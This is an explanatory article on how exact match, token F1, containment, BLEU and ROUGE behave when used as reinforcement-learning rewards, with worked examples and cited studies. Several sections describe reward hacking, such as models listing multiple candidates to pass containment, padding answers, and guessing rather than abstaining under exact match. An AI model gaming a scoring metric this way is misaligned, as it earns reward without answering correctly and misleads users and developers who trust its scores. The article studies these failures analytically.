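# What lexical-overlap scoring teaches models when it becomes a training signal

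## How do exact match, BLEU and ROUGE work, and how does a score become a training signal?

A lexical-overlap metric scores a text by counting the words, or sequences of words, that it shares with a reference, which is an example of a good answer, usually written by a person or a stronger language model. Exact match and token F1 come from question answering, BLEU from machine translation and ROUGE from summarisation. Researchers built them to compare systems without paying people to read thousands of outputs. Developers now also use them as rewards, which are numbers that a model is trained to increase. A language model trained this way gets better at whatever the metric counts, which may not be the task its developers intended.

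Training models on overlap scores is common enough that large companies sell it as a service. OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning lets customers train a model against a score they choose, and the options include BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR (another overlap metric) and fuzzy string matching. Microsoft offers a similar set, along with pass/fail checks for whether an output equals or contains a reference string.

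### Scores for short answers

Suppose a system has to name the author of *Frankenstein*, and the reference is "Mary Shelley". Evaluation code first normalises both strings so that trivial differences do not count. It typically converts them to lower case, deletes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and removes extra spaces, as in AgentFly's *Question Answering Rewards*, the documentation of a software library for training AI agents. This makes "mary shelley." and "Mary Shelley" the same string. Normalisation does not remove differences of wording, so human testers on *Quasar* (2017), a question-answering dataset, lost marks for typing "0" where the reference had "zero".

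Exact match (EM) is 1 if the normalised answer is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) used it for a dataset of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia passages, where every answer is a stretch of text from the passage. A strict comparison makes some sense there, because the system only has to pick out words that are already on the page. But people still pick slightly different stretches. When the researchers scored one crowdworker's answers against those of others, they matched exactly 77.0% of the time. Most mismatches came from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

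Token F1, which Rajpurkar and colleagues reported alongside exact match, gives partial credit. It treats each string as a bag of words, ignoring order but keeping count of repeats, and combines two fractions:

precision = shared words / words in the answer

recall = shared words / words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two fractions, so it is low if either one is low. When a question has several reference answers, the highest score counts. The two monsoon answers are two and four words long and share two words, so their F1 is 0.67. Humans scored 86.8% on SQuAD by F1, which is higher than their exact match score.

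Both scores suit systems that return a bare phrase. Chatbots tend to answer in sentences, so many researchers score them with containment match, which is 1 if the reference answer appears anywhere in the output. *Retrieval as Generation* (2026) normalises the text as for exact match, then requires the reference to occur in the output as one unbroken string. *HiPRAG* (2025), a method for training search agents, uses containment to avoid marking models down for being wordy. Its researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with the containment score 98% of the time. Papers often call this test "cover exact match", but *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (2024) uses plain "exact match" for the share of reference answers that occur somewhere in the output, so a reported "EM" can mean either test.

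The *Frankenstein* question shows how far the three scores can diverge:

| Output | Exact match | Containment | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Mary Shelley or Percy Shelley | 0 | 1 | 2/5 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Percy Shelley | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |

"Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" is the author's fuller name and a correct answer, but it fails both pass/fail tests because the middle name breaks up the string. "Mary Shelley or Percy Shelley" passes containment even though it leaves open which person is the answer. Token F1 puts the four outputs in a sensible order, but it gives "Percy Shelley", her husband, half marks only because they share a surname. F1 also falls as an answer gets longer. In an example from AgentFly's documentation, the output is "Paris is the capital" and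 the reference is "Paris". With the article removed, one word in three matches, so the correct sentence scores 0.5, the same as "Percy Shelley". The library uses that F1 score directly as the training reward, except on yes/no questions, where any answer that isn't an exact match gets 0.

### Scores for longer texts

Two good translations of the same sentence may differ in almost every phrase, so exact match is useless for translation. BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) counts matching fragments instead. *Machine Translation Evaluation* (Papineni, 2002) presented it as a substitute for human judges, who were too slow and expensive for developers who needed to test their systems constantly. With a few professional translations, paid for once, developers could score any number of systems in seconds.

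The fragments are n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words, with n running from one to four. For each length, BLEU takes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Counts are clipped: an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric* illustrates this with the output "the the the cat mat" and the reference "the cat is on the mat". Every word of the output occurs in the reference, so plain precision would be perfect. The reference has only two instances of "the", however, so the third earns nothing and precision drops to 4/5. The full formula is

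BLEU = brevity penalty × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

where p1 to p4 are the clipped precisions for one to four words. The fourth root of the product is their geometric mean, and it is zero if any one of them is zero.

Precision alone would favour very short outputs, since a translator who wrote only the two safest words could get both right. To prevent this, BLEU multiplies the score by a brevity penalty, which is 1 if the output is longer than the reference and exp(1 − reference length / output length) otherwise. An output half as long as its reference keeps about 37% of its score.

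Google Cloud scores two candidates against one reference, "The NASA Opportunity rover is battling a massive dust storm on Mars." The first candidate is "A NASA rover is fighting a massive storm on Mars." Counting the full stop as a word, its clipped precisions are 9/11, 5/10, 2/9 and 1/8, the brevity penalty is 0.83, and BLEU is 0.27. The second candidate, "The Opportunity rover is combating a big sandstorm on Mars", is about as good, but its BLEU is 0 because it shares no run of four words with the reference.

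Results like that matter less in the setting BLEU was designed for, where the software pools n-gram counts over a whole test set before calculating the precisions. Scoring a single text requires smoothing the formula, which means replacing zero counts with small positive values. Smoothing doesn't fix BLEU's other problems. Leaving out "a" lowers the score as much as writing "ESA" for "NASA", and leaving out "not" lowers it only a little, although it reverses the meaning. BLEU also works poorly for short answers, because an answer like "Mary Shelley" contains no three- or four-word sequences to match.

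ROUGE came out of a similar cost problem in summarisation. Lin, in *ROUGE*, noted that even a simple manual evaluation for the Document Understanding Conference, an annual contest between summarisation systems, would take more than 3,000 hours of human work. BLEU asks how much of the output is in the reference. ROUGE, which stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, mainly asks how much of the reference is in the output:

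ROUGE-N = n-grams of the reference that the output matches / all n-grams of the reference

ROUGE-1 counts shared single words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the reference gives recall, dividing by the length of the output gives precision, and ROUGE-L combines the two using a weight that the user sets. The contest's organisers set the weight so high that only recall counted, while an even weight gives F1. Recall doesn't penalise extra words but F1 does, so two training runs that both use "ROUGE-L" may reward rather different outputs.

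In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The outputs "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" tie on ROUGE-2 because each contains one of the reference's three adjacent word pairs, "the gunman". ROUGE-L, with precision and recall weighted equally, gives them 0.75 and 0.5 because the first keeps three of the reference's words in order and the second keeps only two. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so "gunman killed the police" would get a perfect score.

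### From a score to an update

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, which produces outputs that receive rewards. The training software repeatedly samples outputs for a prompt, scores each one, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

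The metric cannot point out which way to adjust the parameters, because the BLEU score of a finished sentence does not change when a parameter does. What changes is the probability of producing that sentence. Policy-gradient methods exploit this. They estimate the direction that raises the expected reward as an average, over sampled outputs, of

(reward − baseline) × gradient of the output's log-probability

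The gradient gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make this output more likely. The first factor, the reward minus a baseline, sets how far to move the parameters and whether to make the output more or less likely. The baseline is typically the average reward for the prompt, and subtracting it reduces noise. Because the reward is only a number, any function that scores a finished text can supply it, including a few lines of string matching.

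In the simplest set-up, the update applies the same multiplier to every token of an output. If "Mary Shelley or Percy Shelley" passes containment while other outputs fail, the update makes "or Percy Shelley" more likely along with "Mary Shelley", which earned the reward. This also holds for long outputs. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, trained a model that searches the web over several turns and then writes its answer between two tags. The reward is zero until the end, when the software scores the text between the tags, and that score applies to the whole chain of searches. They trained their base agent with token F1 as the reward, and they list seven earlier systems that did the same. They regard exact match as too strict and F1 as too generous to wrong answers that share words with the reference.

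Developers have often added a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was before this training. Papers call that starting model the "reference model", which has nothing to do with the reference text. The standard form appears in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At each token, the software subtracts from the reward

β × log(current probability of the token / its probability under the starting model)

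On average this measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and β sets its weight. With β at 0.04, a token that training has made ten times more likely gets a penalty of about 0.09. The penalty protects against the odd wording that a flawed reward can encourage, but many developers have stopped using it. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the guide to a widely used training library, gives the default β as 0 and cites several studies that got good results without the term. With the default settings, therefore, nothing in the training objective keeps the model's wording close to what it was before training.

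GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, is the method that DeepSeekMath introduced and that the Hugging Face library implements. Its predecessor PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) needs a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate the baseline. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, 64 of them in DeepSeekMath, and compares each with the rest:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

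The advantage then replaces "reward − baseline" in the update. Suppose four outputs have BLEU rewards of 0.18, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.22. The mean is 0.20 and the standard deviation is about 0.014, so the advantages are roughly −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 produce the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so a BLEU gap of 0.04, which a synonym or two can cause, carries as much weight in the update as the gap between a failure and a perfect answer.

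A small gap between BLEU scores can reflect a difference in factual accuracy. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which used BLEU directly as a GRPO reward, shows two responses to a request for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and English, that score 0.18 and 0.10. The higher-scoring response gives the figure in the reference, 6.1 billion, and labels the two languages, while the other gives a wrong figure. But BLEU can't distinguish this case from one in which the higher-scoring response merely uses the reference's word "big" where the other uses "large".

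With pass/fail rewards, however, if all outputs in a group pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the probability of such a group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's success rate on the prompt and G is the group size. If the model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, about two in three groups of eight will have zero advantages. Across 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates, Bay and Yearick put the overall share of such groups at 44%.

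A graded score such as F1 can provide a training signal when exact match gives none, but that signal can favor a wrong answer. Suppose the four sampled answers to the *Frankenstein* question are "Percy Shelley", "Lord Byron", "John Polidori" and "Bram Stoker". Under exact match, all four earn 0 and the model doesn't change. Under token F1, the rewards are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, and "Percy Shelley" gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as a lone correct answer would get under exact match. Containment can also penalize a correct answer. In a group of "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley", "Percy Shelley", "Lord Byron" and "Mary Shelley or Percy Shelley", only the last one passes. It gets an advantage of 1.73, while the correct full name gets −0.58, the same as the wrong answers.

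Dividing by the standard deviation is optional. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips this step, which would give the four BLEU rewards above advantages of −0.02, 0, 0 and 0.02, and Hugging Face's library has an option to turn it off. It is unclear how much the division matters in practice. Wan and colleagues found no clear difference between the two versions, but the reward in their comparison appears to have been a right-or-wrong verdict from another language model, which leaves no small gaps between rewards for the division to magnify.

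A metric can also shape a model by selecting preference pairs, rather than serving as a reward in this loop. The developer samples several outputs per prompt, ranks them by score, and stores a high one and a low one as a pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. DeepSeekMath's overview of training methods includes this method, with a fixed rule choosing the pairs. DPO uses only the order of the two scores, so it treats a pair scored 0.22 and 0.18 the same as a pair scored 1 and 0. If the rule is containment, "Mary Shelley or Percy Shelley" would be the preferred output and "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" could be the rejected one.

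### Measuring with a score and optimising it

The evidence for these metrics concerns how well they measure quality. Papineni compared BLEU with human judgments of translations into English and found correlations between 0.94 and 0.99 across four source languages. Lin tested ROUGE similarly, by correlating each summarisation system's average score with its average mark from human judges. An average over hundreds of texts can be accurate even if many of the individual scores are poor, provided the errors affect all systems about equally. The Quasar paper makes that argument for its own dataset, calling the metrics "far from perfect" but suggesting that a comparison between systems might still be meaningful.

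BLEU is less reliable as a training signal than as a test metric. GRPO compares individual outputs for the same prompt, so scoring errors can't average out over a large test set. Training also favors errors in one direction, because each update makes outputs that score too high for their quality more common. Papineni's correlations were measured when BLEU was new, on translation systems that nobody had yet tuned to score well on it. They are good evidence about texts that people and systems produced for other reasons, but much weaker evidence about texts from a model trained for thousands of updates to raise its BLEU.

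Training on a crude metric can lead to reward hacking, in which the measured reward goes up without the model doing the task that the reward was meant to measure. Not every side effect is reward hacking. A model that learns to leave out "Wollstonecraft" because only the short form passes exact match has picked up a narrow habit, but it still answers the question. Learning to name both Shelleys because the pair passes containment is reward hacking, since the model no longer answers the question.

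## How often do string metrics misjudge correctness?

String metrics can score a correct output as wrong (a false negative) or a wrong output as correct (a false positive). Both errors occur even when no model has been trained on the metric. How often they occur depends on both the metric and how the model phrases its answers.

### Correct answers that fail and wrong answers that pass

The table below shows language models' answers to published test questions. The ones about maps and *Grey's Anatomy* come from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which examines how researchers test methods for detecting false statements by language models. The others come from *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which compares string metrics with human judgment. The scores follow from the definitions given earlier.

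| Question | Reference | Output | Correct? | Exact match | Containment | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is one element a topographic map shows? | Relief | Elevation | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Why did the film's director die? | stroke | Anselmo Duarte died due to complications from a stroke | yes | 0 | 1 | 0.22 |
| On what date did the takeover of Enniscorthy end? | 30 April | A long answer ending "the takeover ended on 30 April 1916" | yes | 0 | 1 | 0.12 |
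| How many successful kicks came from 25 to 40 yards out? | 2 | Two field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| How many episodes does season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy* have? | 24 episodes | 23 episodes | no | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Which job did Willi Forst and Elmer Clifton have in common? | actor | Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer | no | 0 | 1 | 0.22 |

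People marked the answer about the stroke as correct and the one about the shared profession as incorrect. Each answer has eight words after normalisation, including its one-word reference, so the two get identical scores on all three metrics and no pass mark can separate them.

The field-goal answer passes containment by accident. The reference "2" appears only inside "25", so "Seven field goals between 25 and 40 yards" would pass too. A stricter version that accepts only whole words would reject the correct answer because it contains "two" rather than "2".

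Ho and colleagues found that units also caused answers to fail exact match, such as "93.5%" and "38 years" when the reference was a bare number. In *VākQA* (2026), a dataset of spoken questions in Telugu, one reference names a region that cyclones affect, while a model listed the states in that region. The model's answer was correct and more detailed than the reference, but it scored 0 on both exact match and F1.

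False positives under F1 usually come from sentences that match except for the word that matters. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, give the example of an Italian sentence meaning "We don't speak Italian" that is translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" Half the words match, so F1 is 0.5, even though both the speaker and the language are wrong. Negation lowers the score even less. Inserting "not" into the sentence about Duarte would leave containment at 1 and lower F1 from 0.22 to 0.20.

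### How far exact match and F1 agree with people

Bulian et al. (2022) and Kamalloo et al. (2023) criticised exact match and F1 for rejecting correct answers in unexpected wording. Ho et al. tested these metrics again with newer models. Eight open models answered questions from four reading-comprehension datasets, and two of the researchers marked 1,288 of the answers as correct or incorrect. Exact match had an average correlation of 0.22 with their marks. Token F1 had a correlation of 0.40 with a pass mark of 0.5, and lowering the pass mark to 0.3 raised this only to 0.45. The best LLM judge, a language model that compares an answer with the reference, reached 0.85.

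The figure of 0.22 probably makes exact match look worse than it is. None of the hand-marked answers from Llama 3.1 70B matched its reference exactly, yet on the larger test sets the same model matched exactly on 61% of questions in the Quoref dataset and 34% in DROP. A random sample would almost certainly include some exact matches, so the hand-marked questions seem to come largely from cases where exact match had failed.

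The larger test sets avoid that problem, but they rely on the LLM judge to decide which answers are correct. On DROP, where many answers are numbers, Mixtral 8x7B scored 0.1% by exact match and 60.6% by the judge. Errors by the judge could hardly explain a gap that large. The two methods also ranked models differently. Qwen 2 72B scored below Qwen 2 7B by exact match (13.9% against 18.1%) but far above it by the judge (78.3% against 48.5%). Exact match underrated some models much more than others, presumably because those models more often put the number in a sentence or added a unit.

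VākQA reports a similar result in a language with far fewer resources than English. Exact match and F1 both correlated with human scores at below 0.5, compared with 0.86 for the best LLM judge.

Nearly all of exact match's errors are false negatives. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual knowledge in language models, sampled a very large number of answers to each question. For one type of question, 669 answers matched the reference exactly, and an LLM judge accepted another 2,887 that did not. The researchers checked 135 of those 2,887 by hand and found 129 correct. If that rate holds for the rest, exact match identified only about one in five of the correct answers.

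However, the judge rejected another 311,324 answers, and exact match rejected all of them too. If the judge was right about those, exact match classified about 99% of all the answers correctly while missing most of the correct ones. High overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a metric would make a good reward, because reinforcement learning needs to reinforce correct answers to hard questions, and these may be rare.

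### Longer answers that are no less correct

Exact match can also be badly misleading about what training did to a model. Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) provide a clear case in *SanSi* because they measured correctness separately. Their model, SanSi, assigns a probability to each option in a list. It runs its input through the same layers several times, and they call each pass a loop.

The researchers trained a small language model, SmolLM2-1.7B, with GRPO, using SanSi as the only reward. The questions came from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. The model produced eight answers to each question. The distinct answers became the options, and each answer's reward was the probability SanSi assigned to it. The reward did not use the reference answers. The runs differed only in the number of loops (one, two, four or eight) after which the researchers read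 SanSi's probabilities, with three runs for each setting.

For the evaluation, another language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, graded the answers to 3,000 test questions against the references. The table gives the averages.

| Reward used in training | Graded correct | Exact match | Token F1 | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.0% | 32.5 | 39.5 | 2.6 |
| SanSi, one loop | 37.5% | 9.6 | 29.1 | 5.5 |
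| SanSi, two loops | 46.0% | 19.6 | 39.5 | 4.3 |
| SanSi, four loops | 51.1% | 29.4 | 45.8 | 3.9 |
| SanSi, eight loops | 52.1% | 32.2 | 47.3 | 3.6 |

With the one-loop reward, exact match fell from 32.5 to 9.6, while the share of answers graded correct went from 37.0% to 37.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. The answers had become twice as long, so far fewer of them were identical to the short references. Correctness did change on some types of question. It rose from 34.7% to 46.3% on questions that chain facts together and fell from 48.0% to 41.2% on one type of comparison question.

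The eight-loop reward led to the opposite mistake. The share of correct answers rose 15 points while exact match barely changed, so a developer who tracked only exact match would have concluded that the training did nothing. A typical answer was "Dr. Socrates (1935)", which fails exact match because the reference was "Dr. Socrates". Token F1 reflected part of the improvement, but it also fell ten points under the one-loop reward, even though correctness had not changed.

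Gan and colleagues trace some of the extra length to their reward software, which treated two answers as the same option if their token F1 was at least 0.8. Adding one word to a two-word answer gives an F1 of exactly 0.8, so the longer version earned the same reward as the shorter one.

Longer answers also rarely seem to have been a way of guessing several times. The grader labelled answers "hedged" if they offered several candidates and one was right. This label went to 0.0% of answers before training and at most 0.7% under any of the rewards. In the eight-loop runs, 17.5% of answers contained the reference plus other words. The grader accepted 95.6% of these as correct and labelled 1.2% as hedged.

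The result depends on the grader's reliability. The grader accepted all 9,144 answers that matched a reference exactly and rejected all 499 answers that the researchers had deliberately paired with the wrong question. When they reworded its instructions and had it grade 500 answers again, it gave the same label 97.4% of the time. These checks cover easy cases and consistency, not agreement with people. Still, the grader would have to make a very large number of errors for a real fall of 23 points to look like no change.

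Containment gave scores much closer to the grader's than exact match did. Before training, 34.5% of answers contained the reference, and with the one-loop reward about 38.5% did. Containment worked well here because hedged answers were rare, and the model had no incentive to hedge because its reward did not depend on containment.

### ROUGE in hallucination detection

Errors in a metric can spread into research that uses it to label data. A hallucination detector estimates whether a model's answer is false, for example from how uncertain the model was when writing it. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are false. Many label an answer false if its ROUGE-L F1 score against a reference answer is below 0.3.

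This cut-off mostly penalises length. If an output of n words contains the whole reference of m words in order, its ROUGE-L is 2m / (n + m), which falls below 0.3 once the output is more than about 5.7 times as long as the reference. With a one-word reference, any answer of six or more words fails, regardless of content. In a real case from *The Illusion of Progress*, a model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replied with a 12-word sentence that named Jane Austen and gave the publication year, 1813. The reference was "1813", so ROUGE-L was 0.15 and the answer counted as a hallucination. "23 episodes", a wrong answer to another question, scores 0.5 and counts as correct.

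The researchers relabelled the answers using GPT-4o mini as a judge and retested the detectors. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. On Mistral 7B's answers to questions from Google searches, a detector based on perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about its own words, scored 0.852 with the ROUGE labels and 0.584 with the judge's labels. This is a drop of 31% from the original score, but the paper reports it as 45.9% because it divides by the lower score.

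On the same answers, answer length alone scored 0.934 as a detector with the ROUGE labels, higher than all six of the more sophisticated methods in the comparison, but 0.634 with the judge's labels. Detectors that respond to length therefore looked good because the ROUGE labels also depended on length. The problem varied in size between models. With Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity's average score was about the same under both sets of labels.

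The paper also reports a human check in which three annotators marked 200 answers. ROUGE had an agreement score of 0.14 with them, against 0.72 for the judge. The researchers deliberately picked answers on which ROUGE and the judge often disagreed, so these scores show which is more reliable when they disagree, but not how often ROUGE is wrong on ordinary answers.

Accuracy on the full datasets gives a better idea of how often string metrics misjudge correctness. With no examples in the prompt, Mistral answered 7.8% of the Google questions correctly according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to the judge. With five examples of short answers in the prompt, the ROUGE figure rose to 20.9%, while the judge's figure fell slightly, to 35.8%. As in the SanSi experiment, the string metric changed with the form of the answers and did not reflect the change in correctness. ROUGE can also overestimate accuracy.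 With five examples in the prompt, Llama's accuracy on SQuAD was 22.0% according to ROUGE and 18.3% according to the judge.

String metrics still misjudge answers from newer models. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions that models answer with lists, had people grade 3,313 list items from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and a Qwen 3.5 model. A ROUGE cut-off agreed with the human grades less often than an LLM judge did, which agreed on 92.8% of the items.

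### Single outputs and whole systems

Papineni found high correlations between BLEU and human judgments, and Lin tested ROUGE, but both used the average scores of whole systems. In *CUS-QA*, Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025) measured correlations for both whole systems and individual answers on the same task. They asked language models questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, and native speakers judged the answers.

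| Metric | Correlation with people, whole systems | Correlation with people, single answers |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| chrF | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| LLM judge (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.95 | 0.79 |

ChrF is an overlap score that counts shared character sequences instead of words, so it penalizes different word endings less. BLEU's correlation was 0.73 for whole systems. The exact size of the gap between the two columns means little, because they use different kinds of correlation and the first rests on only a handful of models. The direction of the gap is expected, however, because averaging reduces random errors.

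To estimate the size of this effect, suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error independent of both the system and the quality. If scores and quality have a correlation of 0.48 for single answers, the error's standard deviation is about 1.8 times that of quality. Averaging over n answers divides the error's standard deviation by √n, so over the 530 questions in the Czech development set, the 1.8 falls to about 0.08, which is small enough to rank systems reliably.

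The model also shows that averaging fails when one system usually writes full sentences and another writes bare names. The first loses points on almost every answer, and a larger test set does not remove the difference. This would explain the reversed ranking of the two Qwen models on DROP.

String metrics fare better on single outputs in translation. Lavie and colleagues organised the 2025 edition of the annual metrics contest at WMT, a machine translation conference, which covered 16 language pairs with about 20 translation systems each. Metrics based on large language models were best at ranking whole systems. On single segments, however, three older reference-based metrics did best. These were the string metric chrF and two metrics that compare numerical representations of words, YiSi-1 and BERTScore. The organisers call this surprising and say it needs more analysis.

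This result is relevant to training because the contest's single-segment scoring checks whether a metric ranks translations of the same source text in the same order as human raters do, and GRPO depends on a similar comparison. A character-based overlap score can evidently do this about as well as any available metric. The result does not support using BLEU, which was also in the contest but is not among the three leaders. The choice of texts may also have favoured chrF. People rated only the half of the texts on which the systems' translations differed most, as measured by chrF, which left out texts where chrF had few differences to work with.

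Open-ended questions are harder still to score, since two good answers may have almost nothing in common. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, compared four models' answers to Reddit questions with summaries of users' replies. BLEU-1, which counts only single words, was below 8% for every model. A similarity score based on a neural network was above 99% for all four, and the researchers conclude from this that the models kept the meaning and changed the wording. But the similarity score was that high even for the model with a BLEU-1 of 0.6%, so it may be high for any two texts on the same topic. The study doesn't show how many of the answers were good. Chang and colleagues offer more direct evidence, in BLEU's favour, from people's preferences between chatbot responses.

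### Where string matching works

String matching works best when a question has few correct answers and few ways to write them. Ho and colleagues left yes/no questions out of their study because exact match and F1 handle them easily. Multiple-choice questions answered with a letter are similarly easy to score, as are many mathematics problems, where rule-based checkers can compare final results.

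String metrics also work well on names, at least when the model writes little else. Libovický and colleagues attribute the strong results of overlap metrics on their dataset to the large number of names in the answers. Most of their reference answers are short noun phrases, about 20 characters long in Czech and Slovak. An output that contains the name of the right village or singer is probably correct, and few wrong answers will share many characters with that name.

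A list of accepted aliases can remove many of the remaining false negatives. Adding "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" to the references fixes the *Frankenstein* example. The method works for people, places and dates, because their variants can be listed in advance. It cannot work for a question that asks for "one element" of a topographic map, because the list of correct answers is open-ended. Aliases also don't help exact match when the model adds an explanation to its answer.

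Fixing the answer format narrows the gap between ROUGE and the judge. When the prompt included five examples of short answers before the Google questions, Llama's accuracy was 28.1% according to ROUGE and 29.2% according to the judge. Without the examples, the figures were 24.2% and 43.2%. ROUGE may still have misjudged individual answers, since errors in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. But the smaller gap suggests that much of the disagreement came from the form of the answers, which a prompt can change without any training.

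## What kind of output does each metric reward most?

A model can get full marks by reproducing the reference, but when it can't predict the reference with certainty, the output with the best average score depends on the metric. We can work out that output from each metric's formula alone.

The calculations below assume that each question has one reference and that the model has an accurate probability for every string that could be the reference. The model then writes the output with the highest expected score, which is the average of its scores against all possible references, weighted by their probabilities. The choice depends only on this expected score, not on whether the output would help a reader. A real model doesn't need to do this calculation, because training updates that keep favouring high-scoring outputs push it in the same direction.

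Suppose the answer to a question is a city. The model gives Vienna a 40% chance, Paris 30% and London 20%, with the other 10% spread over many cities. These are the expected scores:

| Output | Exact match | Containment | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I don't know | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vienna | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Vienna or Paris | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Vienna, Paris | 0 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Vienna, Paris, London | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

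### Exact match rewards a single guess

Under exact match, an output's expected score is the probability that it is identical to the reference, so the best output is the single most likely string. A list of possible answers scores zero.

Exact match rewards the string most likely to match the reference, which may not express the most likely answer. Suppose a model is 55% sure that an event took place in the United States and 45% sure that it was Canada. If the answer is the United States, the reference might be "United States" (50%), "USA" (30%) or "United States of America" (20%). The best of these wordings has a 27.5% chance of matching, while "Canada" has a 45% chance. Exact match therefore favours "Canada", even though the model considers it the less likely answer. A list of accepted aliases would fix this.

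"I don't know" always scores 0, while a guess has some chance of scoring 1. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that this holds for any pass/fail grader that fails abstentions. If the number of plausible answers is finite and one of them passes, at least one must have a non-zero chance of passing, so guessing that answer is better than abstaining. The chance can be tiny, such as 1 in 365 for a stranger's birthday. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. This shows that the model guessed, but not that grading caused it to guess.

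Kalai and colleagues are mainly concerned with benchmarks, which influence the models that developers build and release. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Their argument applies more directly when exact match is the training reward, because the training updates then favour guessing. A search tool doesn't remove the incentive, since guessing is still the better option when the search finds nothing useful.

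A model can lose accuracy by being cautious. In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four models answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain when their two answers disagreed. Abstaining lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.28 under a rule that deducted one point for each wrong answer. A developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected this change, even though it removed many errors.

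Penalties can make abstaining worthwhile. If an error costs L points and abstaining scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − L × (1 − p)

which is positive only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). With L = 1, the model should guess when it is more than 50% sure, and with L = 3, when it is more than 75% sure.

This works only if the software distinguishes abstentions from errors. In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained search agents with several rewards, including versions of exact match and containment that gave +1 for a match and −1 otherwise. "I don't know" gets −1 like any wrong answer, so guessing remains the better choice. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave "I don't know" a separate reward. Changing the size of that reward shifted the balance between accuracy and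 wrong answers, as the formula predicts.

### Containment rewards listing every candidate

Under containment, the expected score is the total probability of all the candidates in the output. Adding a candidate can raise this total but never lower it, so the best output lists everything that might be the reference. For a question about a year, listing every year from 1810 to 1820 has a higher expected score than giving any single one. Listing alternative wordings also helps, as "United States, USA, United States of America" covers all three possible references.

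In *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification*, Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019) analyse the same problem for classifiers that may return several labels when unsure. Recall, one of the scores they consider, gives full marks whenever the set contains the right label, however large the set is, so they regard it as not very useful.

Containment also gives credit however the output uses the matching string. "Vienna, not Paris" passes if the reference is "Paris", so a model can give one answer and earn the reward for another. Adding doubt doesn't lower the score either. "Vienna, but I'm not sure" scores the same as "Vienna", whereas under exact match the extra words reduce a correct answer's score to 0.

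Song and colleagues mention long answers full of extraneous material under a containment reward, which fits the derivation. Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSEARCH*, mention excessively long answers under a reward they call exact match. Strict exact match cannot explain this, because any extra word that survives normalisation reduces the score to 0. They may have used containment but called it exact match.

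### Token F1 rewards short lists and blended answers

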